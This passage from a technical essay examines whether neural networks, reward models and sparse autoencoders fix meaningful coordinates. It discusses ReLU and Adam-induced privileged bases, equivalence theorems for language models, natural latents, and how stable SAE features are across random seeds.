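Nonlinear changes are harder to exclude. If there are no more heads than coordinates, and their scores can vary independently, we can use the heads themselves as coordinates, and every head is then trivially additive. So n heads or fewer can never be enough. With 2n heads or more, the theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues applies if the heads curve in sufficiently different ways. One of their examples amounts, after a shift of one factor, to four heads on two coordinates:

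a + b, a² + b², a³ + b³ and a⁴ + b⁴.

They checked numerically that this example meets their condition on a particular square. We can also calculate the determinant that has to be nonzero, and it is 24(b − a)⁴, so the condition holds wherever a and b differ.

These results do not help when the heads are linear readouts of the same representation, as in a reward model with separate outputs for several qualities. Every such head is additive in every linear basis, so adding more heads does not narrow down the basis. Curved heads must all be additive in the same coordinates, which is a stronger assumption with each added head. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) relaxes the additivity assumption for decoders by allowing some interaction between blocks of factors, and it includes additive decoders as a special case.

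The table lists the coordinates in which each V is additive, ignoring differences in order, sign and scale. For the last column, we also ignore differences that come from transforming each coordinate separately, and the entries apply near points where V is not flat.

| V | If we allow only rotations of a and b | If we allow any linear change | If we allow any smooth change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a + b | All rotations | All linear coordinates | Infinitely many mixtures |
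| a² + b² | All rotations | All rotations | Infinitely many mixtures |
| 2a² + b² | a and b | Infinitely many mixtures | Infinitely many mixtures |
| ab | s and d | Infinitely many mixtures | Infinitely many mixtures |
| a³ + b | a and b | a, with b plus any multiple of a | Infinitely many mixtures |
| a³ + b³ | a and b | a and b | Infinitely many mixtures |
| a²b | None | None | Infinitely many mixtures |
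| Two heads: a² + b² and 2a² + b² | a and b | a and b | Infinitely many mixtures |
| Four heads: a + b, a² + b², a³ + b³ and a⁴ + b⁴, with a ≠ b | a and b | a and b | a and b |

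## Which coordinates does a trained network itself fix?

A linear readout such as 3a + b is additive in every linear basis, so the formula for the score gives no reason to prefer one basis. But the network computes the score from particular numbers, and some of its operations would give different results in other coordinates. Whether a network fixes its coordinates depends on the operations that produce and use those numbers.

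### Weights that absorb a change of basis

If the next layer uses only weighted sums of h, we can apply any invertible change of basis to h and undo it in the next layer's weights, as in the substitution described earlier. If h is itself a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, we can build the change of basis into the previous layer's weights, which gives a network with different weights that computes the same function. Several of the papers below call this freedom a gauge symmetry, a term from physics.

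A measurement that changes under such a substitution depends on the choice of weights and not only on the function. Cosine similarity is a common example. Between the answers with a = 2, b = 1 and a = 1, b = 3, it is 0.71. It stays at 0.71 in the coordinates s and d, because changing to them combines a reflection with a uniform rescaling, which preserves angles. In the coordinates s and b, the answers become (3, 1) and (4, 3), and their similarity rises to 0.95.

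A change of basis also changes which inputs are listed as similar. In the experiments described earlier, Cain listed the ten nearest neighbours of each image's representation before and after the change. The number of images on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, averaged 0.72, so one or two of the ten neighbours typically changed while every prediction stayed the same.

A linear probe works equally well in any linear basis, because its weights can compensate for a change of basis. Researchers can agree to whiten the representation before they compare angles, but as in linear ICA, this determines the coordinates only up to a rotation.

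### What a ReLU fixes

Many networks, including AlphaZero, use a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets each negative coordinate of a vector to zero. Let u be the vector before this step, and suppose we replace it with Au for some invertible matrix A. The next layer can undo the change only if some matrix B satisfies ReLU(Au) = B ReLU(u) for every u, which is possible for very few choices of A.

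1. Let u be −1 in place k and 0 elsewhere. Then ReLU(u) is zero, so ReLU(Au) must be zero as well. Column k of A therefore has no negative entries, and the same goes for every other column.
2. Now let u be 1 in place j and −t in place k, with t at least 0. ReLU(u) is the same for every t, so ReLU(Au) must be too. Entry i of Au is Aᵢⱼ − tAᵢₖ. If Aᵢⱼ and Aᵢₖ were both positive, this entry would start above zero and fall as t grew. So no row of A has two positive entries.
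3. Since A is invertible, it has exactly one positive entry in each row and each column. It can only reorder the coordinates and multiply them by positive numbers.

Applying ReLU to the sum s and difference d can lose information that it keeps in the original coordinates. For the inputs (a, b) = (−2, 1) and (−2, 2), ReLU gives (0, 1) and (0, 2) in the original coordinates. In the coordinates (s, d), the same inputs are (−1, −3) and (0, −4). ReLU turns both into (0, 0), so no later layer can recover the difference in b.

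The proof assumes that u can take any value. If some units are positive for every real input, ReLU never alters them, and we could mix them with positive weights and undo the mixing in the next layer.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested how much a trained network relies on these axes. They took a convolutional network that classified small photographs with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation just before the first layer's ReLU, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. They then repeated this for each following layer. Freezing was necessary because a rotated layer that could still learn might have undone the rotation. Even after retraining, the error rose to about the level of a network whose frozen layers had random weights. Rotating and freezing a single layer also raised the error, more so for deeper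 layers.

A ReLU fixes the axes of a particular network, and another network can compute the same function with different axes. Suppose a and b are never negative. One network can compute a and b in separate units and output 3a + b. Another can use three units, ReLU(s), ReLU(d) and ReLU(−d), and output

2 ReLU(s) + ReLU(d) − ReLU(−d) = 2s + d.

Two ReLU networks can give every answer the same score while computing different quantities in their hidden layers. In either network, if we rotated the hidden layer before the ReLU, the next layer's weights couldn't undo the change. The ReLU therefore lets us identify which quantities a given network computes, but the scores alone don't determine those quantities.

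### Free and fixed places in a transformer

Language models and most reward models are transformers. A transformer alternates attention layers that move information between words with feed-forward layers that process each word's vector separately. Every layer reads from the residual stream, the running total mentioned earlier, and adds its result back. The table gives the main cases and omits refinements that some models add.

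| Vector | Operations that touch it | Changes the weights can absorb |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Linear maps, and division by the vector's overall size | Rotations and reflections |
| Queries and keys in an attention head | Dot products of queries with keys | Any invertible change to the queries, with its inverse transpose applied to the keys |
| Hidden layer of a feed-forward layer or value head, with ReLU | An operation on each coordinate | Reordering and positive rescaling |
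| Final vector of a reward model with a linear readout | Same as the residual stream | Rotations and reflections |
| Output of a layer in AlphaZero | ReLU on each coordinate | At most reordering and positive rescaling |

Dividing by the vector's size rules out stretching, because stretching changes the size, but it still allows rotation, which leaves the size unchanged. The function a reward model computes therefore doesn't fix any axes for its final vector, which is where someone would most like to read off separate values. AlphaZero's value head also begins with weighted sums, but its inputs have already been through a ReLU.

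### Favoured axes in the residual stream

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that in a typical layer of a transformer with 200 million parameters, between 20 and 60 of the residual stream's 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. If the function doesn't depend on the axes of the residual stream, we would instead expect any large feature to lie in a random direction and to be spread thinly over all the coordinates.

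Elhage and colleagues mainly measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable after rescaling it to mean 0 and variance 1. (Subtracting 3 gives the fourth cumulant used earlier, also called the excess kurtosis.) The components of a random direction look Gaussian, so the kurtosis should be 3 if training favours no particular axes. The actual value was far higher but fell almost exactly to 3 after they applied a random rotation to the activations, so training had favoured the original axes.

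They then looked for the cause.

- LayerNorm, the usual normalisation step, depends slightly on the axes. Replacing it with a version that doesn't left the extreme values in place.
- Rotating the whole trained model changed its loss (its average prediction error) much less than a new random seed did. The finished model did not need its axes.
- They trained models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. These models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis in the stream was almost exactly 3.
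- When all layers used the same rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the rotated coordinates in which the layers did their computing. When each layer had its own rotation, they almost vanished.

After ruling out other causes, Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the weights. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the gradient of the loss. Adam instead keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and changes the weight in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second.

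Two weights, p and q, have gradients 3 and 1, and the step size is η. Gradient descent changes them by −3η and −η. Adam's first step divides each gradient by its own magnitude, so both weights change by −η. The same weights can also be described by the coordinates (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2, which have gradients of 2.83 and 1.41. Gradient descent in these coordinates makes the same move as before, but Adam changes each new coordinate by −η, so p changes by −1.41η and q doesn't change.

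Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested the suspicion by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with gradient descent. The excess kurtosis passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. But Adam needed only about a sixteenth as many steps to reach the same loss, so the two runs differed in more than their dependence on axes. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) provides a better control because it keeps Adam's method but calculates the running averages in a rotated basis. This nearly eliminates the extreme values.

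### Adam changes the solution as well as the axes

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that Adam affects what a network learns, not only how we describe what it has learned. The task was to reconstruct a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The model was a product W = UVᵀ, which stays the same if we rotate U and V together. Many different matrices fit the measurements perfectly, so which one the model learns depends on the training method.

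Singh trained models on 12 such problems, starting each from the original U and V and from rotated copies. The table shows how much the fitted matrix W changed, as a fraction of its size.

| Change to the starting point | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering coordinates and flipping signs | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Random rotation that mixes all coordinates | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.332 |

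The numbers near 10⁻¹⁶ are rounding errors. Both kinds of change moved the starting parameters about equally far, so distance can't explain Adam's result. Mixing coordinates matters because Adam squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring ignores signs but doesn't commute with a rotation. When Singh gave Adam a single running average of squares for all the weights, the effect of mixing disappeared.

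Attention heads have the same symmetry in their queries and keys. Singh trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. Both transformers in a pair started out computing exactly the same function, but one had its queries and keys rotated. Under gradient descent they continued to compute the same function, up to rounding error. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end the products of their query and key weights, which rotation can't affect, differed by 56%.

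The coordinates of the data can matter as well. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained a small ReLU network to separate two classes of points in a plane. On the original points, Adam learned a bent boundary close to the best possible one. After the points were rotated by less than 6 degrees, Adam learned a straight boundary that was worse than the one from gradient descent. The gradient descent boundary rotated with the data. Their proof covers a simplified Adam without running averages, and their experiments with the full version found much the same.

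Experiments on large models differ on whether rotating the coordinates slows training. Elhage and colleagues rotated the residual stream without slowing training. But in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a random rotation of the whole parameter space slowed Adam's training of GPT-2 by 16% and of an image transformer by 96%. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) also reports significantly worse results for GPT-2 after such a rotation.

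Rotating the whole parameter space mixes weights from different layers, whose gradients may have very different sizes, so Adam can no longer adjust to each size separately. But when Maes and colleagues rotated only the weights leading into the same unit, they saw no significant slowdown. A rotation calculated from the gradients made training faster than in the standard basis. The standard basis therefore suits Adam better than a random one, but it is not the best available.

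### Why a favoured axis may have no meaning

ReLUs and Adam's running averages have nothing to do with accuracy or brevity, so we need a further reason to think the axes they favour match such qualities. In Singh's matrix problems, rotating the starting point relative to Adam's axes changed its solution by a third but made no systematic difference to how close the solution came to the true matrix.

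Researchers can choose the favoured axes themselves. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer language models with a fixed rotation inserted partway through. Twenty-five runs with thirteen different rotations reached the same quality. Oskin also chose a random basis before training and added a term to the training objective that pushed the intermediate layers to keep their coordinates uncorrelated in that basis. The models adopted it with no loss of quality. Someone who later found this basis in the activations would have identified a real regularity of the network, but one whose directions had been chosen at random.

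*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that deleting the coordinates with extreme values significantly reduces performance, which suggests that they contain knowledge needed for the task. This is compatible with Elhage and colleagues' results, because deleting a coordinate destroys the information in it, while a rotation moves the information elsewhere, where it can still be used with the adjusted weights. The information can therefore matter for performance even if it doesn't have to lie along a particular axis.

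Sometimes the favoured axes match the underlying factors. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) studies networks whose units cannot have negative activity and that keep their total activity and weights as small as possible. Suppose a and b range from −1 to 1, and we add a constant to each unit to keep it from going negative. We could give a and b a unit each, or give a unit to each of the mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The table compares the average sum of squared activities for the two options when every possible answer is equally likely.

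| Possible answers | Units for a and b | Units for the mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of a and b | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| Only those with \|a\| + \|b\| at most 1 | 2.33 | 1.33 |

When all combinations occur, the mixtures have a wider range than a and b, so they need larger constants and incur a larger penalty. If extreme accuracy never occurs together with extreme brevity or extreme length, the mixtures have the narrower range and incur a smaller penalty. Dorrell and colleagues prove a general version of this, with a necessary and sufficient condition. Roughly, the units recover the factors when the set of possible combinations is rectangular enough, after an adjustment for how the data mix the factors. The result holds for networks with linear input and output maps that reach the best solution. It does not cover a large reward model trained with Adam, but it gives a reason why an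 axis might match a factor, and a checkable condition.

### Comparing neurons across networks

If the task determined the axes, separately trained networks should arrive at the same ones, apart from their order. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of image networks from different random starts and matched their neurons one to one to maximize the total correlation. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved the match. Except at the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two networks with random weights.

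Wide networks tolerate noise in their weights, so being able to average the weights of two wide networks with little loss of accuracy is weak evidence that they share axes. Earlier researchers had done this after reordering the neurons of one network to match the other, which seemed to show that the networks were nearly the same apart from order. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging also does less damage in wider networks without any reordering, and even when one of the two networks has random weights.

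Networks can share axes if they share some weights. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into another, froze them and trained the rest from a new random start, the neurons in the two networks matched much better. This happened in both a convolutional network and an image transformer. The early layers apparently set a basis that the later ones keep. Agreement between models derived from the same network is therefore poor evidence that the task requires their coordinates.

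Oskin took language models trained from different seeds and aligned them by their output directions, the vectors they use to score each possible next word. The models' outputs agreed, but the directions in which their intermediate layers held the same concepts were still about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions would be in a space of 768 dimensions.

### Next-word predictors with equal outputs

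For the final layer, there is a theorem about what two models must share. A language model gives the next word (strictly, the next token, which can be part of a word) a probability of

p(y | x) = exp(h(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(h(x)·g(y′)),

where x is the text so far, g(y) is a learned vector for the token y, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, state the following result, which they adapt from Roeder and colleagues (2021). Suppose that

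- two models with the same tokens and the same number of dimensions, n, give every token the same probability after every text, and
- in at least one of them, the vectors h(x) span all n dimensions, and so do the differences g(y) − g(y₀) for some fixed token y₀.

Then there is an invertible matrix M such that, for every text and every token,

h(x) = M h̃(x) and g(y) − g(y₀) = (M⁻¹)ᵀ (g̃(y) − g̃(y₀)),

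where the tilde marks the other model. The proof is short.

1. The logarithm of p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x) is h(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), because the sum in the denominator cancels. This quantity must be the same in both models.
2. Choose n tokens whose differences are linearly independent, and make these differences the rows of a matrix G. With G̃ defined in the same way for the other model, Gh(x) = G̃h̃(x) for every x.
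3. Since G is invertible, h(x) = G⁻¹G̃ h̃(x), so M is G⁻¹G̃. It must be invertible because the vectors h(x) span n dimensions. Substituting this into step 1 gives the relation between the token vectors.

The theorem of Lee and Kondor described earlier requires equal scores. Equal probabilities are a weaker requirement, because adding the same number to every token's score does not change the probabilities, so the result here involves differences between token vectors.

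If a linear map M relates two models' representations, a linear probe that works on one model has a counterpart on the other. And if the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, it is parallel in the other. But M can change angles, and it can mix coordinates, so one model could use a and b while the other uses s and d.

Marconato and colleagues also prove a version that drops the spanning condition and lets the two representations have different numbers of dimensions. Two models then give equal probabilities exactly when the parts of their representations that affect the predictions are linearly related. The remaining parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly. A model that chooses only between "yes" and "no" has one difference vector, so the shared part is a single number, the log-odds. Reward models are much the same, which is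 why two of them can agree on every preference without both representing a and b.

No two separately trained language models meet the conditions exactly. Marconato and colleagues point out that a fixed number of dimensions may be too few to match the true distribution of text, and that the formula never gives a probability of zero, even for sequences that never occur. The theorem also does not limit how far two representations can differ when their predictions are only nearly equal. It is useful here mainly for showing that even perfect agreement on every prediction would not fix the axes.

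### Similarity scores that ignore rotation

A good deal of evidence suggests that networks converge on similar representations. But many popular similarity scores wouldn't fall if the axes differed, so they can't support a claim that networks share axes.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the dot products between the representations of every pair of inputs, which form the table HᵀH if the representations are the columns of a matrix H. Rotating the representations by R gives HᵀRᵀRH, which equals HᵀH, so CKA does not change. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the best-correlated weighted sums in two networks, so its result does not change under any invertible linear transformation. Cain recommends comparisons of this kind because they do not depend on arbitrary choices of basis, which is sensible when the question is whether two networks contain the same information.

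Suppose one network represents a and b, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and another represents s and d. The scores would be:

| Score | Changes it ignores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear change | 1 |
| CKA | Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling | 1 |
| Average correlation under the best one-to-one matching | Reordering and positive rescaling | 0.71 |

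Only the last score shows that the axes differ. Nelson and colleagues found a gap between one-to-one and linear matching in real networks, which is the same effect.

A table of dot products can determine the axes if we also know that the network's responses are non-negative, because rotating a set of non-negative vectors usually makes some of their entries negative. Dorrell and colleagues use this to prove that, for the best solutions of their problems, the dot products fix the responses of individual units, provided the units respond differently enough from one another. This is useful for biological neurons, which can't fire at a negative rate, but a transformer's residual stream can contain negative values.

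### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use probability theory to study convergence, without assuming anything about networks. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model of the same observations, X₁ and X₂. Both models give the observations the same joint distribution but may use different latent variables to explain them. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, which depends on two conditions.

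- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the latent variable.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the latent variable, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is called natural. The standard example is a gas at equilibrium, with X₁ and X₂ as the detailed states of two widely separated regions. We can determine the temperature from either region, and once we know it, the state of one region gives no further information about the other.

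The central theorem is that any mediating variable determines any redundant one. Once the value of the mediating variable is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent. The redundant variable can be calculated from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. A quantity that can be calculated from either of two independent variables must be constant, since otherwise each would carry information about the other. So for each value of the mediating variable, the redundant one has only one possible value.

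If Alice's variable is natural, it is therefore a function of any mediating variable Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that no other kind of variable gives Alice this guarantee, because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, and Alice's variable has to be a function of each. If both agents use natural latents, each variable is a function of the other. When the conditions hold only approximately, as in most interesting cases, knowing one variable leaves little uncertainty about the other.

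The two variables contain the same information because they are functions of each other, but their coordinates can differ. Let X₁ and X₂ be two large batches of answers by the same writer. Suppose that each batch reveals the writer's usual accuracy a and brevity b, and that the batches have nothing else in common. Then (a, b) is natural, and so are (s, d) and (a, b + a³), because each pair determines the others. This allows more freedom than the theorem about next-word predictors, which guarantees a linear relation.

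We could separate a from b by choosing other observations. If X₁ and X₂ were reports on factual errors in the two batches, they might share only the writer's accuracy, and a would be natural by itself, up to a change of scale. Word counts might do the same for brevity. But Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, so the separation would come from the choice of observations.

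Alice can also translate a value function into Bob's variables without changing any scores. But if Alice's function is a³ + b³ and Bob uses s and d, the translated function is not additive, as we saw earlier. Alice and Bob then have the same information and the same scores, but only Alice has a separate value for each variable.

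## Do sparse autoencoders find coordinates that the network fixes?

The function a transformer computes doesn't depend on the choice of axes for its residual stream, so researchers who want to split a vector h into meaningful parts have to get the directions from somewhere else. Many use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are trained to describe each vector using only a few directions from a large set, rather than to find independent coordinates. This approach is based on the guess that a network can represent many things but only a few apply to any one input.

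### How an SAE works

An encoder turns h into a long list of activations c, one for each feature, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

c = σ(W(h − β)) and ĥ = Dc + β.

The columns d₁, d₂, … of the dictionary D are the features' directions, β is a constant offset, and the list c is the code for h. The operation σ sets most of the code to zero. In a TopK SAE, it keeps only the k largest activations. In a ReLU SAE, it removes only the negative ones, so training adds an L1 penalty on the total activation to push more of them to zero. Training adjusts W, D and β to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The directions usually have length 1, which fixes the units of the activations.

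For a score with a linear readout, an SAE gives an additive description straight away:

V = w·h = w·β + c₁(w·d₁) + c₂(w·d₂) + … + w·(h − ĥ).

Each active feature adds its activation times w·dᵢ to the score. The factor w·dᵢ looks like the weight of a separate value, and researchers have interpreted reward models this way. The last term is the part of the score that the SAE failed to reconstruct. It need not be small even when ĥ is close to h overall, because the reconstruction loss does not depend on w.

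### Why sparsity can single out directions

Suppose that for every answer, either accuracy a or brevity b is positive and the other is zero. On a graph, the answers lie along two lines. An answer with a = 2 and b = 0 has sum s = 2 and difference d = 2, so s and d need two nonzero numbers where a and b need one. Up to order and scale, a and b are the only coordinates that describe every answer with a single nonzero number. This holds even though a and b aren't independent, since one is zero whenever the other is positive.

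Sparsity also allows more features than dimensions, which no change of basis can provide. Take three directions in the plane of a and b:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8).

If only one feature may be active, the vector (3, 4) has just one description, 5d₃. If two may be active, the vector (4, 4) has two descriptions, both with positive activations:

4d₁ + 4d₂ = d₁ + 5d₃.

With the readout V = 3a + b, the three features have weights 3, 1 and 2.6. The first description splits the score of 16 into 12 for accuracy and 4 for brevity. The second splits it into 3 for accuracy and 13 for the mixed feature.

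A vector has at most one code with k or fewer nonzero entries if k is less than half the spark of the dictionary D. The spark is the smallest number of directions in D that are linearly dependent. To see why the condition works, suppose two such codes produce the same vector. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, and D maps it to zero. Since any 2k directions are linearly independent, the difference must itself be zero, so the codes are the same. Any three directions in a plane are dependent, so the spark in the example is 3, and uniqueness is guaranteed only for k = 1.

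*Sparse Approximation, List Decoding, and Uncertainty Principles* (2014) gives this condition and one that is easier to check, which is that the dictionary's coherence must be below 1/(2k − 1). Coherence is the largest cosine between any two of the dictionary's directions, ignoring signs. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) credits the coherence result to work by Donoho and others from 2001 and 2003, and notes that the spark result is generally much stronger. In the example the coherence is 0.8, but with two active features it would have to be below 1/3.

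Dictionaries of the size people use can't meet the coherence condition. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions and 40 active features. The condition would require the cosine between every two directions to be below 1/79, or about 0.013, but with that many directions at least one pair must have a cosine above 0.03. The spark condition might still hold, since 80 directions can easily be independent in 768 dimensions. But there are too many sets of 80 to check, and even if every set is independent, some may be nearly dependent, in which case a small error in h produces a large change in the code.

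An SAE also has to learn the dictionary. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that if the m true directions meet the spark condition and k are active at a time, k(m choose k)² suitably chosen examples determine the directions and all the codes, up to order and scale. For three directions with one active at a time, that is 9 examples. For 4,096 directions with 40 active, it is about 10¹⁹⁴. That many examples are enough for the guarantee, but learning may require fewer. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends uniqueness to noisy data, where the recovered directions and codes are only close to the true ones.

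These results compare dictionaries with the same number of active features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) also compares dictionaries of different sizes. It assumes that every h is exactly a sum of at most K "atoms" in positive amounts, that the atoms' directions are distinct enough, and that every combination of K atoms occurs with freely varying amounts. Under these assumptions, no other suitable dictionary can describe every h with fewer than K active features. A suitable dictionary with fewer directions than there are atoms must use at least 2K features for some h. By analogy, someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent one word for the pair. To describe a tree alone, that person would need the new word plus another that removes the sidewalk, which is no shorter than having separate words.

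If a network builds its vectors from sparse atoms, those atoms are close to unique. Whether networks do this is an empirical question. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that near-uniqueness is a strong enough conclusion that it could count against the premise, since sparse autoencoders often disagree with one another in practice.

### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the disagreement between TopK SAEs that were trained on the same activations in the same order and differed only in the seed that set their initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of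 at least 0.7.

Two SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell when the dictionary grew or when more features could be active, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more closely than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common.

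Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One seed produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic description predicted where it was active with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its partner under the other seed responded to fragments of words, and the two had an average cosine similarity of only 0.10. Someone who trained just one of these SAEs would have found a plausible list of features, with no sign that another run would omit some of them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

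Even a shared feature may not represent the same quantity in both runs. The threshold cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and the direction of s = a + b is 45 degrees from that of a. If one run found accuracy and another found an equal mixture of accuracy and brevity, the two directions would therefore count as a match. A match is still good evidence of common structure, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never come this close by chance.

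### A shared region with different axes

Gerasimov and colleagues used the 96 SAEs they trained on GPT-2 to estimate how reliably each feature reappears. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table shows the results for several types of SAE on the same layer, all with 16,384 features. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active features.

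| SAE type | Active features | Variance of h explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The network and layer are the same in every row, so the differences come from the SAEs. The ReLU SAE is the most stable but explains the least variance. Its stability alone is not a reason to prefer its features, since a method's own bias can make runs agree, as with VAEs.

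Training the network does matter, though. Repeating the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights made the stable group collapse, while automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly. Stability therefore revealed a difference between the trained and random networks that the description scores missed.

The unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. Substrings appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones.

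To explain why unstable features still span a reproducible subspace, Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial case in 32 dimensions. They made 80 directions in general position and 20 that all lay in one plane, then formed each data vector by adding 8 of the 100. TopK SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly in every run. The features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs partly recovered the plane itself. The spark condition explains this, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, as d₁, d₂ and d₃ were. Sparsity fixed most of the coordinates but left the same ambiguity within the plane as between a, b and s, d.

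The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises in this way. The region is much larger in GPT-2 than in the artificial case. The unstable features occupied 59% to 65% of the space by a measure of effective dimension, compared with about 80% for the stable ones.

### More data and larger dictionaries

Limited training data does not seem to explain all of the disagreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens in their main GPT-2 experiment, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

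Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used Paulo and Belrose's test for shared features to compare SAEs trained on small samples with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, a BatchTopK SAE (which limits the average number of active features across a batch) shared 2% of its features with the reference after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. A ReLU SAE shared 28%, 41% and 47% at the same points. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so two SAEs can rebuild h about equally well with largely different features.

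These figures may overstate the agreement between independent runs. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched feature has the same position in both dictionaries, such as number 2,782. This would be very unlikely if the runs had different starting weights, so the small and large runs probably began from the same ones. Paulo and Belrose warn of a similar problem with a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, in which every SAE started from the same seed.

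Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features learned from a fixed fraction of the data converge to those learned from all of it as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible fit and that all the best fits have the same features. More data can therefore remove sampling error, but the theorem gives no reason to expect more data to determine which dictionary is learned when several fit equally well.

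The best evidence for fixed features comes from Peng and colleagues, who varied the size of the dictionary and the text. Their theory predicts that a small SAE will recover the most common atoms and that larger SAEs will also recover rarer ones. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger SAEs.

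They also trained SAEs with 16,384 features on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions matched from one collection to another, compared with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15% for principal components. This is more informative than agreement between seeds because it shows that SAE directions depend less on the particular data than principal components do, even though the same data always gives the same principal components.

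The two sets of results can be reconciled if common features are stable and rare ones are less stable. Peng and colleagues' theorem guarantees recovery only for atoms that are common compared with all the atoms left over once the dictionary is full. Common features were also more likely to persist in their experiments. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features tended to be shared by all nine seeds, and that larger dictionaries agreed less. It is uncertain how far results from embedding models apply to the intermediate layers of a language model or to a reward model's final vector.

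Small dictionaries can also merge atoms. In one SAE with 4,096 features, a single feature responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. The SAE with 131,072 features had separate directions for these. If someone used the smaller dictionary to split a score into separate values, all three subjects would appear to share one value.

### The same dictionary with different codes

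Most of these comparisons concern directions, but an additive description of a score also requires the activations. Nelson and colleagues prove that agreement on the directions doesn't guarantee agreement on the activations. For some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs every h just as accurately from the same directions but activates different features on some inputs.

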